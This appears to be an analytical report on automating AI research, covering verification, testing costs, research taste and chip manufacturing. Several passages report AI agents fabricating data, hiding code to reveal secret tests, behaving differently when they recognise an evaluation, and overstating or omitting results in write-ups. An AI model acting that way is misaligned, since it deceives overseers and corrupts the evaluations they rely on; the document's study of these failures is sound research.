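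The less reliable signals cover more tasks. A proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, but it can't test whether a model gives better advice, because nobody can write that claim as a theorem. A model can state its confidence about anything, but that signal is less reliable. Learned judges fall between these two in reliability and coverage. The MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena work, which Chen and colleagues cite, found that language-model judges agreed with people about 80% of the time but had biases, including toward longer answers and their own answers.

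Chen and colleagues observe that the loops with the strongest results use the top two kinds of signal. They call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law, and some of it may reflect which problems are convenient to study. The Mirror Loop experiment tested the bottom of the ranking more directly. Models from three providers criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds without any outside check. The amount of change fell by 55% over the rounds, and most of the changes were rewording. A single verification step in the third round restored progress.

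### Four ways a loop can fail

A model that judges its own work tends to make the same errors in judging as it made in the work. Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop. For example, a model that answers questions about images can earn rewards for agreeing with itself while making little use of the image. Training models on other models' output can also cause model collapse, in which rare cases disappear.

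Tasks can lose diversity when a model is rewarded for setting useful problems, because it may settle on a narrow type that reliably earns the reward. The solver then has nothing new to learn. Long conversations between models similarly drift toward the same themes, whatever the starting topic.

All three problems show up in numbers that the loop already produces, such as how varied its outputs are or how closely its rewards follow the model's confidence. Frame lock-in, where a loop keeps pursuing a goal that is no longer worth pursuing, doesn't show up in these numbers. It can happen even when the loop has a reliable verifier, varied tasks and rising scores. For example, if a lab's agents spent a year getting better at short programming problems while the lab's customers moved on to month-long projects, every number inside the loop would still look good.

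Evidence for frame lock-in is scattered, partly because noticing it requires a view from outside the loop. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents had access to records of earlier failed attempts at a research problem. The records sped up their work but could also keep a capable agent from trying a different approach.

### Picking a winner by a noisy score

A loop can overestimate its progress even with a sound test and an honest system, because the candidate with the highest score is usually also a lucky one. Suppose a lab tries N changes to a model. Their true effects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation τ of 1 point, and each test score contains an independent random error with a standard deviation σ of 2 points. On average, the top-scoring candidate has:

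apparent gain = m × √(τ² + σ²)

real gain = m × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

Here m is the average highest value among N draws from a standard bell curve.

| Candidates (N) | m | Apparent gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

Four fifths of the winner's apparent gain is luck, however many candidates the lab tries. The inflated score can also lead the lab to reject better models in the next round. If the lab tried 100 candidates and now requires any new one to beat the winner's recorded gain of 5.6 points, it would reject about nine in ten candidates that are truly 2 points better than the winner.

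Retesting the winner on new problems corrects its score, but the lab makes a better choice by testing every candidate more carefully at the start. Testing 25 candidates four times each, with new problems every time, takes as many test runs as testing 100 candidates once. It halves the random error, and the real gain rises from 1.1 to 1.4 points even though the lab has tried only a quarter as many ideas.

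### What checking costs

Checking can use most of the tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, in a self-improvement loop. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) compared an agent that never changed with five methods for learning from experience by updating notes, skills or the scaffold. The tests used two base models and two series of tasks: 105 changes to software projects and 89 command-line jobs. Each task was scored before the agent could learn from the result.

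To test proposed changes, three of the methods reran the agent on tasks it had already done. All three used more tokens on improving the agent than on doing the tasks, in one case 3.9 times as many. Testing took between 75% and 94% of the tokens spent on improvement. In one setting, a method called EvoSkill used 497 million tokens just to retest versions it had already kept, compared with 182 million for doing the 89 tasks.

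The learning method that used the fewest tokens did no testing. After every four tasks, the model revised a short note of lessons from its recent failures, and the agent read the note before later tasks. This method matched or beat the accuracy of the three testing methods in every setting and used 66 to 71% fewer tokens on average.

The comparison shows that bad testing wastes money, but it doesn't show that loops can do without testing. Two of the three methods, EvoSkill and Meta-Harness, judged each change on only two or four recent tasks. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time, its score on four tasks has a standard error of 23 points, so such a small test can hardly distinguish good changes from bad ones. The note was also only slightly more accurate. With one of the models, it solved 70 command-line tasks and Meta-Harness solved 69.

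ELITE, a system that Huxiu describes, avoids most of this work by merging the code of several candidates without first scoring each one on tasks. Its score on a software engineering benchmark rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. Two systems that scored their candidates did slightly better, but one took about three times as long and the other about nine times. ELITE's developers still needed the benchmark to find out whether the merged agent had improved.

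Automated testing uses compute rather than human work, so it limits how fast an AI development loop can run but doesn't make the loop depend on people.

### When agents report on their own work

A lab that lets agents run its experiments also relies on their reports. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested whether agents would admit that they couldn't finish a task. It used 33 research tasks that no one could complete honestly, three for each of 11 kinds of misconduct. Seven models tried every task, and human annotators compared their reports and logs with the researchers' prewritten checklists.

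Of the 231 runs, 36 (15.6%) involved misconduct, and 34.2% involved misconduct, unsound methods, or both. Claude 4.6 Sonnet committed misconduct once, and Kimi 2.5 Pro did so 12 times. When data were missing, all seven models made some up, and they differed only in whether they disclosed it. In one task, the data file contained only nine column headings. Claude reported loading 2,400 rows of sensor readings and then issued a maintenance schedule.

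The researchers also removed the instructions that pressed agents to finish, and undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The agents still made up data just as often instead of stopping, but they disclosed it more often.

These rates don't apply to ordinary research, because every task was designed to elicit bad practice, and labs have since released stronger models. But no model tuned its work on the test data or reported only the favorable measures in the tasks designed to tempt it to, so models can evidently learn some rules of honest research.

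Reading an agent's report is a poor way to catch these problems. In ResearchArena, another project in Chen and colleagues' survey, coding agents did research and wrote papers. An automated reviewer that saw only the papers rated the best agent's work as highly as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviews that also covered the code and results showed that this rating was too high. Searching the logs for each number wouldn't be enough either, because it would miss misattributed numbers, which an agent produced but reports for the wrong experiment. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes these from invented numbers.

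### Tests that run out

Tests quickly become too easy for new models. Anthropic notes that scores on SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software bugs, went from the low single digits to nearly 100% in two years. CORE-Bench, which asks them to reproduce published research, went from about 20% to nearly 100% in fifteen months. Once every new model gets almost everything right, a test can no longer show which model is better, and somebody has to write a harder one.

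METR's tests show how much human work evaluation takes. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and times them. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This works only if the suite includes tasks that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added that month, ran from 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached the suite's limit in May, when METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

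People also decide which successes count. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) describes the model hiding code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon is 11 hours if such attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. Software flags suspicious runs, but several people review them before METR settles the scores.

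AI could in principle write the harder tests. METR tried this for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models designed new evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is the most direct evidence that writing tests still requires people, though it comes from one organization, whose staff were judging AI's attempts at their own specialty.

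Someone must also decide what a test should reward. If a new model solves more programming tasks than the old one but invents facts more often, somebody has to decide how much each matters before any measurement can show which model is better. In an Anthropic project from April 2026, agents designed every experiment, but people had written the scoring rubric.

### Models that recognize a test

Safety is harder to test than ability, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. It is less clear how much this changes their behavior.

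*SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, including controlling robots, and searched their visible reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it was suspicious and 39% of the others. But suspicion may not have caused the difference, since an obviously dangerous request could prompt both suspicion and caution. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but then guessed that it was probably supposed to pour a liquid as instructed, and did so.

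Other findings conflict on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models act much the same whether or not they remark on being tested. But the lack of a remark is weak evidence that a test had no effect, because *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them act more safely even when they never mention a test. Some of the disagreement may come from treating several abilities as one, a problem that *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) raises after experiments on 37 open models.

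One possible remedy is to adjust the model's internal activity during tests. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then used this method to make it behave as it did with real users. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. One outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

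METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behavior was easy to see, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model showed much less bad behavior, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A better safety score may mean either that the model is safer or that it hides its faults better. People judge which it is today, but they don't yet have a reliable method, so training an AI to copy them would not solve the problem.

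### Who checks the checker?

AI systems can already detect some problems with their own tests. Chen and colleagues' A-Evolve-Training ran the whole post-training process for a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks, with no human in the loop. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the top human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, the system detected that its development score kept reaching new highs while its results on the external test stayed flat, and it began to penalize candidates for high development scores. Other researchers are building systems, such as the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluator improves along with the agent.

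A common reply is that the checker must also be checked, and if another model does this, that model needs checking too, without end. This is a serious problem when the checkers are copies of each other. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of faults. If a second reviewer is just as good but misses faults independently of the first, only 1% get past both. If the second reviewer is a copy that misses exactly the same faults, 10% still get through, no matter how many more copies are added.

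The loop needs an independent check, but a person doesn't have to provide it. A-Evolve-Training detected that its score was misleading by comparing it with outside results. A proof checker or the outcome of a larger training run can also provide this check. No higher authority checks human judges either, and labs trust them partly because later results have shown when they were right.

People could come to trust an AI judge in the same way wherever results arrive soon enough to correct its mistakes, as they do in much of the work on coding and training efficiency. This wouldn't work for choosing goals, because test results can't show that a goal was wrong. It also wouldn't work for judging a model that behaves well in every test but would do serious harm after its release, because the correction would come too late.

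## Research taste: choosing problems and ideas

Research taste is judgment about which problems and ideas deserve effort, which results to trust and when to stop. Anthropic lists it as an area where people have the advantage over Claude for now. A lab with a good verifier can reject bad changes, but someone still has to think of good ones, and testing the bad ones uses time and compute.

Taste consists of at least four different jobs, and AI is much better at some than at others. Suppose a lab's models lose track of their instructions during long tasks:

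| Part of taste | Example |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Deciding that this fault deserves a month of work more than slow training does |
| Proposing the idea | Suggesting that the model practice restating its instructions as it works |
| Choosing the next step | Deciding, after a small test fails, whether to try a larger model or different data |
| Judging results | Deciding whether a 2-point gain is real, and whether to drop the idea |

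### Proposing an idea

Epoch AI tested whether AI agents can invent a training method as good as one that people recently invented (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing one, doing everything from thinking of ideas to running the experiments and analyzing the results. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the human-invented method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

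On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times, the legitimate part of the method achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain, and even that seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by luck more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out. Both models also gave long explanations of mechanisms that had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work those mechanisms drew on.

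Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score, using a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO, which it never credited. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 didn't match the original result even when the researchers gave it the text of the paper.

The first failures are hard to blame on a lack of ideas alone, since agents that had the idea in the later attempts also fell short. The standard was also very high, because SDPO is a published success and most human teams with the same budget would presumably not have invented anything as good. To compare AI with people fairly, Epoch AI would have to give several human teams the same task and count how many succeeded.

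Agents have done better on problems where they can test an idea quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks can measure. They also collected ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours to develop one. On average, the agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours of testing and revising.

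That contest favored the agents, because the people submitted a single idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. But the researchers also tried starting the agents from the human ideas, and this didn't improve the agents' results. This was in effect a small removal test, and the agents didn't need human ideas on these problems.

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI has produced ideas that experts had sought for decades. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) gives a method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The method makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls finding such a method a huge open problem and says his wife spent about two years on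 it. He quotes Khanna, Putterman and Song as writing that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified the proof, then simplified and clarified it.

Another example concerns coloring the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to prove that this takes at least five colors. OpenAI later announced a proof that it takes at least six. The proof reduces the question to a better-behaved kind of coloring and rules that kind out. Mathematicians had studied similar colorings before, but the computer scientist William Gasarch considers it new to use them to settle the question for every coloring. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026), he reports that he had wrongly assumed AI had searched for a bigger network.

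So AI can have original ideas, and its poor performance against SDPO needs another explanation. One possibility is that a model can try many lines of proof in an hour, whereas testing each new training method takes a long run and gives a noisy result. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) suggests other reasons progress might differ between fields, including how much labs have spent on training models for each. It adds that labs may keep advances in AI methods confidential, in which case the public record understates AI's contribution to them.

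Proposing ideas for a well-posed mathematical problem is now at level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, because people's remaining role is mostly to pose the problem and check the answer. The public evidence supports no more than level 3 for proposing new training methods.

### Choosing the next step

Researchers spend much of their day making small decisions about what to try next. Anthropic tested Claude on these decisions using Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers investigated open-ended questions such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, the company found a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher chose the better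 next step.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher in 51% of these 129 moments. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat the researcher in 64% of them.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so this result does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than they do. A model and a researcher with equal ability, whose choices vary in quality, would each win half the time over all moments. But the model would win 75% of the time in the moments when the researcher's choice was in the worse half of the researcher's own range, and 25% of the time in the rest.

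Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose every moment in research resembles one set or the other, and let p be the share that are detours. Claude's overall share of wins is then:

0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

This exceeds one half only if p is above 0.68. Researchers presumably don't make the wrong decision more than two thirds of the time, so in the spring of 2026 their judgment was probably still better than Claude's.

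The judging method also widened the gap between the two sets. The judge had the result of the researcher's step but no result for Claude's suggestion, which nobody had carried out. It therefore compared Claude's idea with a known failure at detours, where the idea might also have failed if tried, and with a known success at strong moments.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more reliable than either figure, since both models were tested on the same moments. It amounts to about 17 more wins, which is probably more than chance. Claude's suggestions at such moments could already save researchers time, but researchers don't know when they are about to take a detour, since they would avoid it if they did. For now, choosing the next step is around level 3, where Claude contributes a good deal and a person still makes the decisions.

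### Judging results and knowing when to stop

Agents have done worst at deciding what their results mean. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in July in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then had the researchers who wrote the paper grade the agent's answer as if they were reviewing it for a leading conference. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same question. Salvaggio cited this experiment as evidence that agents don't change course.

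The researchers used two papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and called for a detector that flags new data that differ from what such a model expects. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6.

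Both sets of authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and much like their own early approaches. The problems began when the first results came in. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent considered and dismissed six approaches within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors who had posed the question, called this reasoning a "huge leap".

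The agents had dismissed these ideas after small tests, often on artificial or hand-picked data. A small test easily misses a real effect. Suppose an idea's true benefit equals the test's standard error, and the agent keeps only ideas that score at least two standard errors above the baseline. The agent will then keep the idea only 16% of the time. If it tests six such ideas, it has a 35% chance of rejecting all six.

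The agents also handled criticism badly. Each could call on a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. In response, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, but never looked for a better approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools. Both runs ended with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

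These agents were more honest than the ones in Epoch AI's test. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents tended to make bold claims at first and then withdraw them. Both groups still had trouble with noisy evidence. Epoch AI's agents reported lucky scores as progress, while these agents treated weak tests as proof that an idea had failed.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the answers. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report instead that they had nothing worth publishing. Some of the main researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this. But bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, because both papers broke the conference's page limit and would have been disqualified anyway. When the researchers repeated the table project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's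 own scaffold, they saw nearly all the same failings. Labs have since released stronger models, but nobody has published a repeat with them. On this evidence, judging results was at about level 2 in mid-2026.

### When a project comes with a score

Agents have completed at least one long AI research project successfully. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The project measured success as the share of a gap that a method recovers:

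share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a method that reached 70 would recover half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours of work and used about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another as they went.

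Anthropic calls this an open-ended project, while Kirgis and colleagues list it among tasks that a machine can score. Both descriptions are accurate, because the agents could choose any method but had a fixed goal. After each experiment, they could see from the score whether they were getting closer. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide what would count as an answer, and their only feedback was reviewers' complaints.

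However, the score didn't show whether the discovery was useful. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic deploys, possibly because the agents found methods that suited the small models in the experiment. A score based on those models could not have revealed this. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and presumably people also thought to try the methods on larger models. So the agents supplied the ideas and next steps for this project, but not the standard for judging whether it had worked.

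### Choosing the problem

In all of the successes above, people chose the problem. The minimum spanning tree question was decades old, and the coloring question was even older. *Polynomial Lower Bounds for Steiner Shortcuts via Test Functions* (2026), a paper on shortcuts in networks, shows the same division of labor in more detail. ChatGPT 6 Astra found the main result, which refutes a conjecture, with very little human interaction. Its proof was complicated, and the authors worked out a simpler and more general method, which Astra then used to obtain a stronger result. People had the idea of applying the method to two other problems, although AI produced the first proof for one of them.

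This pattern is weak evidence that AI can't choose problems, because people have rarely asked it to; they naturally start with questions they already want answered. The closest thing to a test is Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work, which includes planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. But that average also covers jobs such as graphic design, so it is a poor measure of how well the models plan research, and even a good plan doesn't show that the project was worth choosing.

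The difficulty is choosing among possible projects, not coming up with them. Anthropic reports an explosion of new ideas and initiatives among staff who work with its models, far more than the company can pursue. There is little data for training a model to choose better, because it may take a year to find out whether a choice was right, and nobody finds out what the rejected projects would have produced.

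Choosing problems may be easier in AI development than in mathematics, though. A lab already knows that it wants a more capable and reliable model, and many problems become obvious when something breaks or a score stops rising. An agent could work through those without much taste. It would need more taste to decide that a whole line of work will yield little more, or that the lab should pursue an ability that no benchmark measures yet. I would rate the public evidence on these decisions at level 2 at most.

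### Does taste matter if most progress is incremental?

Anthropic answers the objection that people still hold the most important job with an argument that the job matters less than it seems. It has five steps:

1. Paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart. An example is the transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models.
2. In between, most progress comes from the cycle Clark describes, of scaling up and fixing what breaks.
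3. Claude already excels at this kind of work.
4. Progress therefore depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly.
5. So AI could automate much of what advances the frontier, even without good taste.

There is good evidence for the first two steps. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, 77 successive records have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, a 32-fold speedup. The average record cut the time by about 4%, but some ideas gained much more, such as Muon, a new rule for updating a model's weights, which gained 21%.

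But finding a small improvement can still take taste, which weakens the third step. Contributors credited AI systems with helping on only four of the 77 records, all of them recent. In a separate experiment on similar code, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes in two days. Only about 20 of them, or one in 35, helped, and together they cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy hadn't found these improvements himself, so the agent's persistence was valuable even though most of its choices were wrong.

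That success rate was good enough because each test took only minutes. The main objection to the argument concerns the fourth step, since experiments on large models are expensive and a lab has limited compute. If each experiment costs c and a share p of them succeed, the average cost of a useful result is:

c / p

If one experiment in 35 produces a useful result, each useful result costs $350 when experiments cost $10 each and $3.5 million when they cost $100,000 each. A researcher with better taste, who succeeded one time in seven, would lower those costs to $70 and $700,000, saving $280 per useful result in the first case and $2.8 million in the second.

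A lab can also make up for a lack of taste by using more compute. Import AI (2026), Clark's newsletter, reports that the start-up Intology's research agent beat the human baseline on PostTrainBench, but only with huge amounts of compute. Labs keep costs down by testing ideas on small models first, but someone then has to judge which gains will hold at full size. One method that Anthropic's agents produced didn't transfer cleanly. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article by the team behind the shadow evaluations, also suggests that compute limits could slow progress even if agents acquire better judgment.

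In a more cautious version of its argument, Anthropic supposes that Claude never develops good taste. People would then spend most of their time setting directions, which is a single-digit percentage of the work, and each person would steer far more of it than before. This is a convincing argument that development would speed up, but it doesn't show that development could run without people, because an input can be a tiny share of the total and still be necessary. If the people setting directions left, agents could go on scaling and fixing things for some time, but nobody knows how soon they would run out of worthwhile things to fix. Kirgis and colleagues, for their part, acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

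Taste may also be an ordinary skill that models learn late. Anthropic compares it to explaining jokes, which models failed at for a time and then learned. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a lab might train taste through reinforcement learning, using a verifier that reliably judged the quality of research to supply the reward. Their reviewing agent correctly rejected every draft it saw, but all of the drafts were bad, so the experiment couldn't show whether the agent would recognize a good one.

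## Chips, electricity and construction

A lab whose agents choose poor experiments can partly compensate by running more experiments, if it has enough chips and electricity. AI now does a good share of chip design. It does much less of the work of manufacturing chips, building data centers and supplying power, because most of that work is physical and few robots can do it yet.

### From a design file to a running server

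To design an AI chip, engineers decide what it must do, describe its circuit in a special programming language, check the description for errors, and use design software to work out where billions of transistors and their wires should go. They then send the finished layout to the factory, a step called "tape-out".

At the factory, or fab, lithography machines use light to project the chip's layout onto a silicon disc called a wafer, one layer at a time. Between exposures, other machines etch, coat and clean the wafer. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States, puts the number of steps in the thousands, and a wafer can take months to go through them. Memory chips go through a similar process. Packaging then joins the processor and its memory on a common base, and technicians install the result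 in a data center.

No single company does all of this. OpenAI developed its first chip, Jalapeño, with the chip company Broadcom, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures it, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. The most advanced chips also require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

| Step | What AI does | What other machines do | What people do |
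|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Proposes and improves circuits, helps with checking | Design software places the parts and simulates the circuit | Decide what to build, direct the work, approve the tape-out |
| Building lithography machines | Could help with design and planning | Grind and measure precision parts | Assemble, install and calibrate each machine |
| Fabrication | Looks for causes of defects and better settings | Carry and process the wafers | Maintain and repair the equipment |
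| Memory and packaging | Similar analysis of defects | Make, stack and join the chips | Maintain the equipment and set up new production lines |
| Construction | Helps with planning | Ordinary building machinery and a few robots | Most of the work on site |
| Electricity | A minor part | Generators and automatic controls run from minute to minute | Build, fuel and repair plants and power lines |
| Running the servers | Watches for faults and diagnoses them | Software moves work away from broken servers | Replace parts, repair power and cooling |

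An ordinary machine can remove a human input from AI development as well as an AI model can. The overhead carriers that move wafers around a fab may contain no AI, and would score 0 on Epoch AI's scale, but nobody has to carry the wafers. An auditor of the physical inputs should therefore ask only whether a person is needed.

### AI in chip design

Claims about AI in chip design were controversial for years. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement learning system could arrange a chip's large blocks at least as well as human experts, in under six hours. Other researchers tried to reproduce the method and found that existing tools often did better. Google replied that these researchers had skipped the system's pretraining and given it too little compute. That dispute was about one step in chip layout, while agents now work on many steps.

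Engineers judge a circuit by its power (how much electricity it uses), performance (how fast it runs) and area (how much silicon it takes up). More circuits fit on the same chip when each one is smaller. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI helped optimize the chip's arithmetic circuits, so the team could fit more computing performance into it. AI also explored different implementations and shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and checking. The team went from an initial design to tape-out in nine months.

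In November 2026 OpenAI published more about this work in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. OpenAI describes the improvements to Jalapeño's circuits as expert-level and reports significant gains on hardware from AMD, another chip company. It also had its models improve existing RISC-V processor cores, whose basic instruction set anyone may use, and design a new core from a specification.

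These results show that AI contributes to the design of real chips, but not how much it sped up their development. In its earlier announcement of Jalapeño, OpenAI attributed the nine-month development time to its engineers, Broadcom's expertise and its own models, which it said accelerated "parts of" the process. Nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison. Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times more work per watt than Nvidia systems on three public models, but that efficiency reflects the whole design, including decisions about memory and networking that people presumably made.

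The comparison between AI and human experts is cleaner for the software that runs on the chip. Each new family of models needs its own kernels, and for selected parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by human experts. A new chip is of little use until somebody writes this software, so AI can shorten the wait both before and after a chip is made.

*Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares two levels at which AI agents can design circuits. At the lower level, the agent specifies how data moves through the circuit at every tick of its clock. At the higher level, it writes something closer to an ordinary program, which a compiler turns into a circuit. In the best method, the agent designed at the higher level, then refined the compiler's output at the lower one. Over 11 tasks, the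 resulting designs ran 2.6 times faster on average than designs that agents wrote directly at the lower level. The study did not compare agents with human engineers. The tests used reprogrammable chips, so nothing had to be manufactured.

Other projects give agents longer jobs. *CHIA* (2026), which presents an open framework for designing hardware and software together, cites two reports by the Verkor team. One describes an agent that built a processor capable of running Linux, and the other describes an agent that built an AI accelerator in 80 hours. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Synopsys, a leading maker of commercial chip design software, are developing a model to operate such software for engineers.

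Circuit design suits AI because software is good at checking the results. A formal checker can prove that a smaller circuit gives the same results as the original, and other software can estimate its speed and power use before anyone makes it. I would put improving a well-specified circuit at level 4, since people mostly set the target and approve the result. Designing a whole AI chip is closer to level 3, because someone has to predict what models will need when the chip arrives, and correcting a wrong prediction takes another full cycle of design and manufacture.

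Jalapeño is also only a partial substitute for outside chips. It is designed to run finished models, not train new ones, so OpenAI remains highly dependent on Nvidia, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out. The chip could still contribute indirectly to the next model by running the agents that do research or generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

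### Why a nearly empty fab still needs people

Leading fabs already make wafers with hardly anyone in the room. The Samsung engineer describes them as fully automated except for equipment maintenance and repair. Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe* reports that people are barely present in the cleanest production areas in Arizona, Korea, Texas and Taiwan. The chipmaker STMicroelectronics plans to deploy more than 100 humanoid robots over the next few years to handle wafers and load machines in fabs designed decades ago. Modern fabs use specialized equipment for those tasks.

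Maintenance is the small but essential human input to a chip factory, or fab. Technicians regularly inspect, replace and calibrate parts before they fail, and SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, calls this reliance on manual work a key constraint on fully autonomous fabs. If the technicians left, a fab would keep making chips for a while, but its machines would fail one after another. Since every wafer has to pass through all the steps, losing one kind of machine could stop the whole line.

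Chipmakers want to close this gap. Cleanroom Technology's *SK Hynix to build AI‑driven autonomous fab by 2030* describes the memory maker's plan to have AI optimize production, detect defects and schedule maintenance. Samsung has presented a similar vision in which humanoid robots inspect equipment, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026). A fab without people would also need robots to take machines apart and put them back together, which is harder than inspecting them or scheduling repairs. The engineer gives the example of a robot that confuses two similar seals and fits the wrong one. Because the machines cost $300 million, a fab would want months of evidence that robots were more reliable than its technicians.

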